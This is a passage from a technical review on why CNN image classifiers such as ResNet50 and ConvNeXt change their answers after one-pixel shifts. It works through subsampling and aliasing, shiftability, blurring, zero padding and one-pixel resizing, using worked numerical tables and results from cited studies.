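| Half-pixel steps over the same range | 73.65% |
| Fractions of a pixel, up to one pixel in each direction | 77.82% |

The last row, the most relevant one here, shows that about 5% of the photographs this network labels correctly can get a wrong label after a shift of one pixel or less. Allowing whole-pixel shifts of up to 31 pixels raises that share only to about 7%. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different shifts and different numbers of them, but it again suggests that a small shift is enough to expose most of the weakness.

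Large shifts and rotations raise a separate difficulty because they can cut off part of the object or leave black corners. In their ICML workshop paper *Lost in Translation: Modern Image Classifiers still degrade even under simple Translations*, Kurscheidt and Hein (2022) objected that earlier searches had not excluded either possibility. They used ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the objects, and searched for a shift and rotation that made a classifier fail. They kept the whole object in the picture, zooming if necessary, and allowed no black padding. Accuracy still dropped consistently across a large set of classifiers.

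This is good evidence that missing objects and artificial borders don't fully explain the results of worst-case searches. It is less informative about one-pixel shifts, because the search could also rotate and zoom the picture and move it much further.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on shifts mostly propose fixes and test an ordinary network only for comparison. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested a VGG-16 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs from 160 classes, shifting them by up to 50 pixels in each direction. To avoid black borders, they tiled copies of each photograph into a mosaic, moved it and cut out the centre, which has the same effect as a cyclic shift. Averaged over all positions, accuracy was 64%, about nine points lower than for the centred photographs.

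They attribute this loss mainly to the network's final part, which treats each position in the last feature map separately instead of averaging over the map. That explanation doesn't apply to ResNet50 or ConvNeXt, which do average. The nine points also measure accuracy lost over fairly large shifts, not the share of answers that change after a one-pixel shift.

In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) tested modified networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-pixel pictures in 100 classes. The modified networks kept every answer when the picture shifted. They report this as a significant improvement on ordinary CNNs, so the ordinary networks must have changed some of their answers. A one-pixel shift covers seven times as large a share of the width of a 32-pixel picture as of a 224-pixel picture, so these results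 aren't directly comparable with those from ImageNet.

Michaeli and Soudry's 2025 shift tests were on transformers. None of this newer work repeats the one-pixel crop test on a current convolutional network, so the ConvNeXt results from 2023 and 2024 remain the best guide. They show a clear improvement over ResNet50, but the problem hasn't disappeared.

### Black frames, lost pixels and near ties

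Critics can reasonably object that nobody asks a classifier to label a small photograph in a black frame. Azulay and Weiss's results partly support this objection. For the more modern networks, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of predictions when the embedded photograph was close to 220 pixels in size, and about 30% when it was close to 100. The high rates therefore depend heavily on shrinking the photograph to a size that was rare in training.

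Crop shifts use no frame, and 2% to 14% of them still change the prediction. The objection therefore means that the 20% and 30% figures can't serve as estimates for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't rule out the effect. The framed tests are still a fair check of full invariance, which would cover unfamiliar pictures too. Azulay and Weiss contrast full invariance with partial invariance, which covers only patterns similar to the training pictures. The crop results show that even partial invariance is incomplete.

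Crop shifts have the opposite drawback, because some of the scene leaves the picture. A sideways shift of one pixel removes one column out of 224, about 0.4% of the pixels. Shifman and Weiss ensured that this column never contained part of the main object, and 5.50% of shifts still changed ResNet50's label. The rates are higher in the black frame, where nothing leaves the picture. The cyclic shifts of Michaeli and colleagues also preserve every pixel, though they create an unnatural seam, and 5.2% of them changed ConvNeXt-T's label.

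For larger shifts, the loss of information can matter. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their search with networks trained on pictures that had a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view. On CIFAR-10, which has 32-pixel pictures in ten classes, this raised accuracy under the worst shift from 66% to 83%, so cropping had apparently caused much of the damage there. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst shift instead fell from 60% to 28%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because the networks in the two versions had different training pictures, but it shows that a classifier can fail badly on shifted photographs even when nothing has been cropped.

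A narrower form of this objection still applies to one-pixel shifts. A new column of pixels enters the picture, and the network may respond to it even if it shows only grass or sky. A crop shift is therefore never a pure translation, although that column would not change a person's answer.

The possibility that predictions change only when two classes are nearly tied is harder to dismiss. For crop shifts, the mean absolute change in the outputs lies between 0.027 and 0.058, which is too large if the outputs hardly move and only exact ties flip. But changes of this size can overturn only a modest lead. If the top class loses 0.04 and the runner-up gains 0.04, the prediction changes only if the gap was smaller than 0.08.

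For the PyTorch ResNet50, going from crops to black frames multiplies the share of changed labels by 3.3 but the mean absolute change in probability by only about 2.2. Label changes also grow faster than changes in probability for the other four networks in the table. The likely reason is that the networks are less confident about small framed photographs, so a probability change of a given size changes more labels.

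In an appendix, Azulay and Weiss plot both measures against a network's confidence in its top-1 prediction. Confident predictions are less sensitive to one-pixel changes. One network's confidence also helps predict how sensitive other networks will be to changes in the same photograph, so some photographs are harder for networks in general to classify consistently.

Some of the changes may be harmless swaps between two labels that fit the photograph about equally well, or between two wrong labels. Not all of them are, because the worst-case tests count only photographs that start with the correct label and lose it. For ConvNeXt-T, that happens to about one in twenty correctly classified photographs when they shift by at most one pixel. Near ties are probably a large part of why some photographs change label and others don't, but they don't explain why a one-pixel shift moves the probabilities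 by several percentage points.

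## How subsampling inside the network turns a one-pixel shift into a different answer

Zhang demonstrates the problem with a row of eight values, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two keeps the larger value of each pair, which gives 0 1 0 1. A cyclic shift of one pixel changes the pairs, and the same pooling then gives 1 1 1 1. If the network then applies global average pooling, the average rises from 0.5 to 1, although the input row still contains the same pattern.

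The table separates the two steps that make up max pooling.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

Taking the maximum is equivariant, so the two zeros in its output move one place to the right with the input. Subsampling is not equivariant, because it always keeps the same places. It keeps both zeros before the shift and discards both after it. A convolution with a stride of two also consists of an equivariant operation followed by subsampling, so all strided layers have this problem.

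### Which shifts leave the output unchanged

If the row moves by a second pixel, the zeros land in kept places again and the output is 1 0 1 0, which is the original output shifted by one place. Equivariance therefore holds for even shifts, which Zhang calls periodic-2 equivariance. Each further stride of two doubles the period. A two-pixel shift in the picture moves the half-size map by one step, but the map must move by an even number of steps for equivariance to hold through the next strided layer, so the picture must shift by a multiple of four pixels. After five such layers the period is 32 pixels.

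This number, the product of all the strides, is the total subsampling factor *s*. Apart from edge effects, the architecture guarantees an unchanged feature vector only if the picture moves by a multiple of *s* both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in *s²* whole-pixel shifts. Azulay and Weiss put the factor for InceptionResNet-V2 at 45 in the first version of their paper and at 60 in the later version. A factor of 60 would mean that exact invariance holds for only 1 in 3,600 shifts. Both figures seem too high. In Keras' *inception_resnet_v2.py*, which defines the network, five stages halve the map, so the factor is 2⁵ = 32 and the share is 1 in 1,024. The ImageNet versions of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet-v2 that Zhang tested also halve the map five times. The correction makes no difference for a one-pixel shift, since one is not a multiple of 32 or of 60.

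Mouton and colleagues point out that a subsampling factor of *s* allows up to *s²* different versions of the output for the same picture. With a factor of 32, one photograph can have as many as 1,024 different feature vectors, depending only on how it lines up with the network's grid. Shifting the photograph from one alignment to any of the other 1,023 doesn't have to change the answer, but the same answer isn't guaranteed.

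Alabau-Bosque and colleagues showed this periodicity in 2026 by testing a simple network, with a pooling layer and global average pooling, on shifted images of handwritten digits. With a pooling size of two, accuracy peaked at shifts of two, four and six pixels and dipped in between. When they changed the pooling size to three or four, the peaks moved to multiples of that number. This is good evidence that the fixed grid is the cause, because a general difficulty with unfamiliar positions would not produce peaks that follow the pooling size. A VGG-16 that they modified to average its maps at several depths still had regular bands of lower accuracy. For digits on a 128-pixel canvas, however, the loss was at most about four percentage points.

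### Where equivariance disappears in a VGG network

Zhang traced the loss of equivariance through a complete network, a 13-layer VGG for the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10. The network has five blocks of convolutions, each followed by max pooling with a stride of two, and a final classifier. For every layer and every possible cyclic shift, Zhang enlarged any smaller feature maps to the size of the picture, then compared the shifted picture's maps with the original picture's maps shifted by the same amount. If a layer is equivariant, the two sets are identical.

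Apart from the shift itself, the feature maps of the original and shifted images were identical in every layer up to and including the maximum in the first pooling step. Differences appeared with the subsampling that immediately follows. Zhang plotted these differences as a square with one point for each shift. After the first pooling step, the square shows a dotted pattern, with perfect agreement at even shifts and deviations at odd ones. Each later pooling step doubles the distance between the points of perfect agreement. After the fifth, each map has shrunk to a single value and the period is 32 pixels, so agreement is guaranteed only for shifts that wrap the picture back to its starting position.

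This experiment isolates the effect of subsampling well, because the cyclic shifts and wrap-around filters rule out border effects, and every other operation before the classifier is equivariant to whole-step shifts on its own map. When Zhang trained the network without randomly shifted copies, it gave two random shifts of the same picture the same label 88.1% of the time. Without subsampling, and with global average pooling before the classifier, that figure would have been 100%.

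### What the sampling theorem requires

Losing equivariance is not always serious. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies max pooling with a window and stride of two to a steadily rising row, 0 1 2 3 4 and so on. The output is 1 3 5 and so on, or 2 4 6 and so on after a one-pixel shift. The two outputs have no number in common, but each even number lies midway between two odd ones, so the even numbers can be worked out from the odd ones. This fails in Zhang's example, where the kept values are 0 1 0 1 and the midpoints between them are all 0.5, but the discarded values are all 1.

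The Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem gives the condition under which such a reconstruction is possible. It treats a row of values as a sum of waves, with slow waves describing gradual changes and fast ones describing fine detail. Regularly spaced samples determine the whole row if there are more than two of them for every cycle of the fastest wave. With a stride of two, each wave must take more than four pixels to complete a cycle. With a total factor of 32, it must take more than 64 pixels, which is over a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel picture.

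Faster waves don't simply vanish when a network subsamples them. They turn into slower waves that were not there before, and these can move in the wrong way. Take a row with a bright pixel in every third place:

| Position | Full row | Every second value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| One pixel to the right | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 |

The full row has moved to the right, but the subsampled row appears to have moved one place to the left, equivalent to two pixels in the full row. The same effect in time makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, describe aliasing as a translation by the wrong amount and sometimes in the opposite direction.

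In this example the sum of the kept values stays at 2, so global average pooling would hide the error. At a stride of two, only the fastest possible wave, which alternates from one pixel to the next, can change the sum. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, derive this from the frequencies in the signal, but it also follows from simple addition. Before the shift, let *T* be the sum of the whole row and *D* the sum of the kept values minus the sum of the discarded ones. The kept values then sum to *(T + D)/2*, and after a one-pixel shift they sum to *(T − D)/2*. For the maxima in Zhang's example, *T* is 6 and *D* is −2, so the two sums are 2 and 4.

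*D* would therefore be the only problem for a network that averaged its map directly after a single strided layer. But real networks apply more filters and ReLUs after subsampling. If one feature appears to have moved left and another right, a later filter that detects a particular arrangement of the two can respond quite differently, which changes the averages too.

### Shiftability

Signal processing researchers described this problem long before modern CNNs. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) studied wavelet transforms, which use convolution and subsampling to separate a signal into bands of coarser and finer detail. They chose a signal that produced a single non-zero value in one of three bands. When they shifted it by one sample, non-zero values appeared across all three bands. They concluded that a system built from convolution and subsampling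 can be exactly invariant only to shifts that are multiples of all its subsampling factors.

They proposed a weaker requirement, which they called shiftability. A subsampled representation is shiftable if the values it kept are enough to calculate the response at any position in between. In the notation of Azulay and Weiss, *r(x)* is the response of a filter at position *x*, the *xᵢ* are the positions that the network keeps, and *B* is a fixed set of interpolation weights. Shiftability means that, for every *x*:

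*r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)*

Simoncelli and colleagues show that this amounts to the condition in the sampling theorem. In a shiftable map, the kept values may still change when the picture moves, but they contain the same information.

For classifiers, the important consequence is that averaging a shiftable map gives an invariant result. Azulay and Weiss prove this by adding up both sides of the equation over all positions *x*:

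*Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)*

The inner sum, *K*, is the same for every kept position, because each position uses the same weights moved to a different place. (In one dimension, *K* equals the stride.) The left side is the sum over the full map, which stays the same when the picture shifts. The sum over the kept positions is the left side divided by *K*, so it can't change either. Global average pooling would then give an exactly invariant feature vector, even though the network had discarded most of the map.

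Azulay and Weiss use a part detector to illustrate what goes wrong without shiftability. A part detector is a filter that responds to one part of an object, such as a dog's nose. Suppose it responds only when centred exactly on the nose, so that its map contains a single 1 among zeros. With a stride of four in one dimension, subsampling keeps the 1 for only one in four positions of the nose. For the other three, the average of the subsampled map is zero, the same as if the image contained no nose. In two dimensions, subsampling keeps the 1 for only one position in sixteen.

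If the detector also responds, more weakly, when it is slightly off centre, its map might read 1 2 3 4 3 2 1. A stride of four then keeps the 4 alone, a 3 and a 1, or two 2s, depending on the position of the nose, but the sum is always 4. This map is not perfectly shiftable, because its pointed peak contains some fine detail, but it contains none of the waves that could change the sum at this stride. Shiftability is enough to make the average invariant, but this example shows that it is not necessary.

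### Why blurring before subsampling is not enough

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a map before subsampling it, which spreads each response over its neighbours. Zhang's BlurPool repairs strided layers this way. Azulay and Weiss show with a short calculation why blurring can't guarantee invariance. They place a single bright pixel at each of two neighbouring positions in turn, blur it with the filter 1 4 6 4 1, and keep every second value. They then apply a ReLU with a bias of 5, which subtracts 5 from each value and replaces negative results with zero.

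| Step | Bright pixel in fourth place | Bright pixel in third place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| After max(0, *x* − 5) | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows correct the published table, which gives 0 6 0 0 and a sum of 6 for the pixel in third place. Those numbers would be right for a function that passes every value above 5 unchanged. With an ordinary ReLU, the sums are 0 and 1. The conclusion still holds, because a one-pixel shift determines whether there is any response.

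Blurring has made the two sums equal, but the individual values still differ. One position gives two 4s and the other gives a 6 with a 1 on either side. A ReLU acts on each value separately, so a threshold of 5 removes both 4s and leaves part of the 6.

Even an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every wave too fast for the grid and leaves the others untouched, doesn't solve the problem. After subsampling, one position of the bright pixel gives a single 1 among zeros. The other gives two values of 0.64 in the middle, with −0.21 on either side of them and smaller values further out. (The exact central value is 2/π, or about 0.6366, but the paper prints 0.6336.) Both rows add up to 1, but subtracting 0.8 from each value and then applying a ReLU changes the sums to 0.2 and 0.

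Some non-linear functions don't cause this problem. Simoncelli and colleagues prove that a representation is shiftable exactly when the sum of its squared values never depends on the shift, and the squares in both of these rows add up to 1. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that extends this to all higher whole powers, but it can't be right as stated, because the cubes of the same two rows add up to 1 and 0.5. Their main point about ReLU still holds, because the two subsampled rows differ in their individual values however strong the blur, and a threshold treats them differently.

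Blurring limits the detail that reaches a strided step, but not the detail that later ReLUs add. When a ReLU cuts off the lower half of a smooth wave, it leaves sharp corners, which contain higher frequencies than the original wave. Azulay and Weiss show that a layer after a strided step gives the same output as it would if the network kept full resolution, spread out its filters to match, and subsampled only at the end. Each later layer therefore behaves as if the network had subsampled that layer's full-resolution output, including any detail that ReLUs added after the blur. How much they add depends on the learned weights and biases, so no blur filter can guarantee invariance in advance.

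This matters only after the first subsampling step. A ReLU acts on each pixel separately, so it is exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts. But once the network has halved the map's resolution, a one-pixel shift of the image moves the map by only half a pixel, and after five halvings by a thirty-second of a pixel. A ReLU is no longer equivariant to these fractional shifts.

Gruver and colleagues measured how much each layer of a trained network contributes to the equivariance error. They calculated how quickly a layer's output departs from equivariance under an extremely small shift, and multiplied this by how much later layers amplify or weaken the error. Across 100 ImageNet pictures, much of the error in all the convolutional networks they analysed came from subsampling and from non-linear functions such as ReLU. In ResNet50, each layer's share was almost the same for rotation and scaling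 as for shifts. They take this as evidence that aliasing, rather than something specific to translation, is the main source of all these errors. But they measured fractional shifts, for which even the ReLUs before the first subsampling step cause errors, so their results may overstate the role of those early ReLUs when a picture moves by exactly one pixel.

Normalisation layers, which bring the values in a network to a common scale, can also contribute. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that such a layer is equivariant to whole-step shifts only if its learned scale and offset don't vary with position. To be equivariant to fractional shifts, the layer must also calculate the spread of the values over the whole map.

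### Sensitivity in deeper layers

If subsampling distorts the feature maps a little more at each stage, deeper layers should be less stable. Azulay and Weiss tested this in the first version of their paper. They chose feature maps at random, moved ten photographs across the frame and counted how often the sum over a map changed by more than 20% of its mean. The sum over a shiftable map would never change. In ResNet50 and InceptionResNet-V2, these changes were more frequent in the deeper layers.

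The maps for the kuvasz suggest why. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 produced a blurred patch. Its shape changed as the dog moved, but its sum stayed about the same. In the two newer networks the responses were sharper, and a map in the last layer could respond clearly at one position of the dog and not at all at another, as the narrow part detector does.

Azulay and Weiss attribute the difference to pooling, which they regard as a form of blurring. All five halvings in VGG16 use pooling, whereas ResNet50 uses pooling for one and strided convolutions for the other four. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive. Zhang notes that max pooling doesn't suppress aliasing the way averaging does, and the PyTorch versions of VGG16 and ResNet50 changed their answers about equally often in the one-pixel crop tests.

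In the later version of the paper, Azulay and Weiss made the comparison within a single network. They attached readouts, simple classifiers that use the output of an intermediate layer, at different depths. Sensitivity to one-pixel shifts was below 5% for readouts from early layers and rose with depth. Because the layers belong to the same network, differences in training images or image preparation can't explain the increase. The result also counts against the idea that the instability comes from the input pixels and later layers gradually reduce it.

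It doesn't show how much of the increase comes from subsampling itself. A deeper layer follows more strided steps, but it also follows more filters and ReLUs and covers a larger part of the picture. A readout from an early layer also has less specific information. Its answer may be stable because the averages it relies on, such as the amount of vertical edge in the picture, hardly depend on exact alignment.

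### Networks without subsampling

Azulay and Weiss tested the role of subsampling more directly by training two networks similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy. In the one-pixel black-frame test on shrunken pictures, only the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant, even though it had not been trained on pictures of this size.

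This is the clearest evidence about what causes the failures, because the two networks learned from the same pictures and were about equally accurate. If small objects or the black frame were enough to cause the failures, both networks would have failed. These conditions make a network with subsampling more sensitive, but they don't affect one whose architecture guarantees invariance. The test can't separate the distortion in the strided layers from what later ReLUs add to it, because removing the strides removes both. It also used only small pictures, and the networks were only modestly accurate.

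Without any subsampling, the last feature maps of ResNet50 would measure 224 by 224 instead of 7 by 7, with 1,024 times as many positions to compute. Azulay and Weiss themselves consider removing subsampling unrealistic for larger pictures.

Removing the strides also helps only if the network averages its final maps. Mouton and colleagues found that subsampling sometimes made networks more stable. They trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how similar the outputs were for a picture and a copy shifted by up to ten pixels, where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. With five-by-five pooling windows, similarity rose from 0.618 without subsampling to 0.791 with subsampling by a factor of eight. With two-by-two windows, it fell from 0.630 to 0.610.

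In their explanation, a stride distorts the pattern but also shortens the distance it travels, since a shift of eight pixels becomes a single step after subsampling by eight. Large pooling windows reduce the distortion by making neighbouring values similar. In the row 2 2 3 3 1 1 2 2, for instance, a stride of two gives 2 3 1 2 whichever value of each pair it keeps. The shorter distance helps networks whose last layer treats each position of the final map separately. In ResNet50 and other networks with global average pooling, the average doesn't depend on where the pattern lies, so the shorter distance doesn't help and the stride only adds distortion.

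## What padding, image borders and one-pixel resizing add

The proof that an average over the last feature map doesn't depend on position leaves out the edges of the image. When a filter three pixels wide is centered on an outermost pixel, it extends one pixel past the edge, where there is no value to multiply. Most networks therefore surround each map with a border of made-up values, called padding, which also keeps the map from shrinking at every layer. These values are nearly always zeros, and they give the network information about position.

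### How zeros at the edge mark position

We can pad a row of eight ones with a zero at each end and apply the filter 1 1 1, which adds up three adjacent values. We can then pad and filter the result the same way.

| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 2 3 3 3 3 3 3 2 |
| 2 | 5 8 9 9 9 9 8 5 |
| 3 | 13 22 26 27 27 26 22 13 |
| 4 | 35 61 75 80 80 75 61 35 |

The input is the same everywhere, but the first layer gives 3 inside and 2 at the ends. Each further layer spreads this difference one place inward, and wider filters spread it faster. By layer 4, no value is 81, which every value would be without borders. *Don't Think It Twice* (2024) reports a similar test on a network for pulse signals, with a constant input of ones and averaging filters. After the fifth layer, the padding zeros had affected more than half of the outputs.

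With padding, a filter can also move a response off the edge of the map. The filter 0 0 1, for example, makes each output a copy of the pixel to its right. The row 0 1 0 0 0 then gives 1 0 0 0 0, but the row 1 0 0 0 0 gives only zeros, because the response would fall one place to the left of the map. The one-pixel shift removes the response completely, even though the stride is one and there is no aliasing.

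Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can learn to detect where an object is in an image. They placed the same small picture in the top left or the bottom right corner of a larger one and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had a single layer with one 5-by-5 filter, followed by a ReLU and a step that keeps only the largest value in the map. It made no errors, whereas a network that ignored position could only have guessed.

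### Position information in trained networks

To test how far the border's influence reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 pixels, put each one in two opposite corners of a black 112-pixel square, and added a black margin of up to 512 pixels on every side. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, could still tell the corners apart with a margin of 128 pixels. No pixel in a 224-pixel picture is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the border can influence the whole picture. Filters from ordinary ImageNet training worked further from the border than random ones. But at least the last layer of every network was trained to report location, so the experiment shows that location information is available without showing that classifiers rely on it to recognize objects.

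Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze the weights from ImageNet training and attached a readout consisting of a single 3-by-3 convolution without padding. They trained the readout to produce a map that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the picture shows. They scored its output by rank correlation with the correct map, where 1 means the same order throughout and 0 means no relation.

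| Input to the readout | Photographs | All-black picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 0.012 | 0 |
| VGG16 features | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.933 | 0.987 |

The black picture gives the clearest evidence. Nothing in it distinguishes left from right, so the readout must be using something that the network itself adds. The signal also grows with depth, as the rows of ones would suggest. For photographs, the correlation was 0.101 with features from VGG16's first block and 0.657 with features from its fifth.

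When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation for photographs fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Padding therefore supplies much of the position signal, though the weights had been trained with padding, so removing it may have lowered the correlation for other reasons too. In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents it.

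An experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert seems to contradict this. They trained a four-layer network to classify images by whether a red block was left or right of a green one. In the training pictures, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

| Border handling | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
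| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution pads the image with enough zeros that every filter weight is applied to every pixel, so the map grows slightly at each layer. The networks with full convolution or wrap-around padding scored the same on both sets, so vertical position didn't help or hurt them. The network with ordinary zero padding mostly classified by height instead of colour order, and the one without padding almost always did.

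The two findings can both be right because the tests measure different things. Removing the padding also removes the marks it leaves at the border, so a featureless picture gives a featureless map, and a readout cannot recover position from it. But the outermost pixels still enter fewer sums than the central ones, so a filter can miss an object near one edge and detect it near the other.

Ordinary classifiers probably contain such filters too. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) concludes that the vast majority of models trained with a fixed padding value are likely to have units that respond to padding. These units aren't necessarily a fault. Skies tend to be at the top of photographs and sofas at the bottom, and Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use location where it actually separates the classes. Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 to label every pixel in an image, and the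 average overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without.

The problem is clearest in a traffic light detector that Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) examined in *Mind the Pad*. The detector found a small, plainly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the car had moved forward a little. To see what the network adds by itself, they fed it a picture of zeros. The second layer's average feature map was constant except for a one-pixel border. This border thickened in later layers, and from the eighth layer on, lines spread inward from it. These lines made the detector favour "background" in one band near the top of the picture. A traffic light inside the band scored 7%, but the same light scored high when they moved the scene up or down far enough to take it out of the band.

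When Alsallakh and colleagues replaced the zeros with mirrored values from the map's edge, the detector could find lights in the former blind band even before retraining, which is strong evidence that the zeros caused the blindness. A local distortion should do less damage to a classifier like ResNet50, which averages over the whole map, than to a detector, which scores each location separately. Alsallakh and colleagues also note that ImageNet objects mostly lie away from the edges.

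### One extra pixel and uneven padding

Padding and stride together make a network sensitive to the exact size of its input. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two along a row of pixels with one zero of padding at each end. The table shows which values the filter covers at each step, with *x₁* as the leftmost pixel.

| Width | Values under the filter | Output for a row of ones |
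|---|---|---|
| 8 | (0 x₁ x₂) (x₂ x₃ x₄) (x₄ x₅ x₆) (x₆ x₇ x₈) | 2 3 3 3 |
| 9 | (0 x₁ x₂) (x₂ x₃ x₄) (x₄ x₅ x₆) (x₆ x₇ x₈) (x₈ x₉ 0) | 2 3 3 3 2 |

When the input is eight pixels wide, the filter reaches the zero padding on the left but not on the right. Adding a ninth pixel makes it reach the padding on both sides, so the average output falls from 2.75 to 2.6 even though the new pixel has the same value as the others.

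Alsallakh and colleagues found that for a network with five strided layers, such as ResNet or MobileNet, to pad evenly throughout, the side of the image must be a multiple of 32 plus one, such as 193, 225 or 257. At the standard size of 224, the padding is uneven at every strided layer. ResNet's first layer, which has a wider filter, uses three columns of zeros on the left and two on the right at this size. In a ResNet, a 224-pixel image produces maps with sides of 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. A 225-pixel image produces maps with sides of 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, so the final average covers 64 positions instead of 49.

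When filters are trained on 224-pixel images, their left and top sides overlap the zero padding more often than their right and bottom sides do. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filter near the strided layers was visibly asymmetric. They retrained five networks on 225-pixel images, made by adding one constant row and one constant column, each on a randomly chosen side. The filters became much more symmetric, and accuracy rose in all five networks, by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points. ResNet50 went from 75.65% to 76.01%. Some of this gain may come from the larger feature maps, since their size changed along with the padding.

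When the last window in a pooling layer doesn't fit completely inside the map, some programs drop it and others keep it. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment software, took ResNets trained with software that drops the window and tested them, without retraining, with software that keeps it. The photographs were unchanged, but the layer sizes imply that the map after pooling grew from 56 by 56 to 57 by 57, and the last map from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8.

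One extra row and column at the edge of an internal feature map lowered accuracy by 2.40 percentage points for ResNet-18, 0.85 for ResNet-34, 1.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for ResNet-101. For each network, the share of photographs whose label changed is at least as large as the drop in accuracy.

### Separating the padding from the frame

A one-pixel shift doesn't change the size of the input, so the network's zero padding stays in place and only its distance from the object changes. In an embedded-image test, the black frame is part of the input, and the network adds its own zeros outside it. Replacing the black with inpainted surroundings changes the filters' input next to the photograph but leaves the internal padding as it was. Azulay and Weiss found that answers changed whether the surroundings were black or inpainted, so the hard edge of the frame can't be the only cause.

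The best evidence for how much the internal border contributes is a test by Kayhan and van Gemert on 200 ImageNet classes. They trained each of four ResNets with ordinary zero padding and again with full convolution, both with and without BlurPool, Zhang's blur before subsampling. The table gives each network's consistency between two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels.

| Network | Zero padding | Full convolution | Zero padding and BlurPool | Full convolution and BlurPool |
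|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.43% | 88.38% | 88.32% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.62% | 90.12% | 89.21% | 91.53% |
| ResNet50 | 90.21% | 91.36% | 91.68% | 92.75% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.76% | 91.71% | 92.36% | 92.86% |

Full convolution alone removed between 10% and 20% of the disagreements. In ResNet50, it lowered the disagreement rate from 9.79% to 8.64%, a drop of 1.15 points. BlurPool alone lowered it by 1.47 points, and the two together by 2.54, nearly the sum of their separate gains. If both corrected the same fault, combining them should help little more than using the better one alone. The border and the subsampling therefore look like largely separate causes.

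These figures are only a rough guide to one-pixel shifts. The displacements are much larger, and full convolution also made the networks more accurate on shifted pictures, which tends to raise consistency by itself. Zhang's experiment with wrap-around filters had already shown that subsampling alone can break equivariance. The edge of the picture still matters when subsampling no longer causes this problem. Shifman and Weiss found that even a network that is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts can respond to a one-pixel crop shift.

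Training can hide part of the border effect. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compares ways of filling the border in networks that sharpen low-resolution pictures. Zeros are a very poor guess at what lies beyond the edge, but the networks learned to reduce the error near the edge to roughly the same level with every method. The overall error was slightly higher with zeros, which fits the idea that the network uses some of its capacity for the correction. This result concerns picture quality, and training a classifier may do less to encourage such a correction.

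### Resizing a picture by one pixel

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, gives the rule by which resizing software usually finds where to read each new pixel. For a picture that grows from 100 to 101 pixels while its left edge stays fixed, it becomes:

*g(n) = (n + ½) × 100/101 − ½*

Here *n* is the new column's number, counting from zero, and *g(n)* is its corresponding position in the old picture. Because *g(n)* usually falls between two old columns, bilinear interpolation mixes them, giving more weight to the closer one.

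| New column | Position in old picture | Content moves by | Mixture of old columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.005 | 0.005 pixels | column 0 |
| 25 | 24.75 | 0.25 pixels | 25% of column 24, 75% of column 25 |
| 50 | 49.5 | 0.5 pixels | 50% of column 49, 50% of column 50 |
| 75 | 74.25 | 0.75 pixels | 75% of column 74, 25% of column 75 |
| 100 | 99.005 | 0.995 pixels | column 99 |

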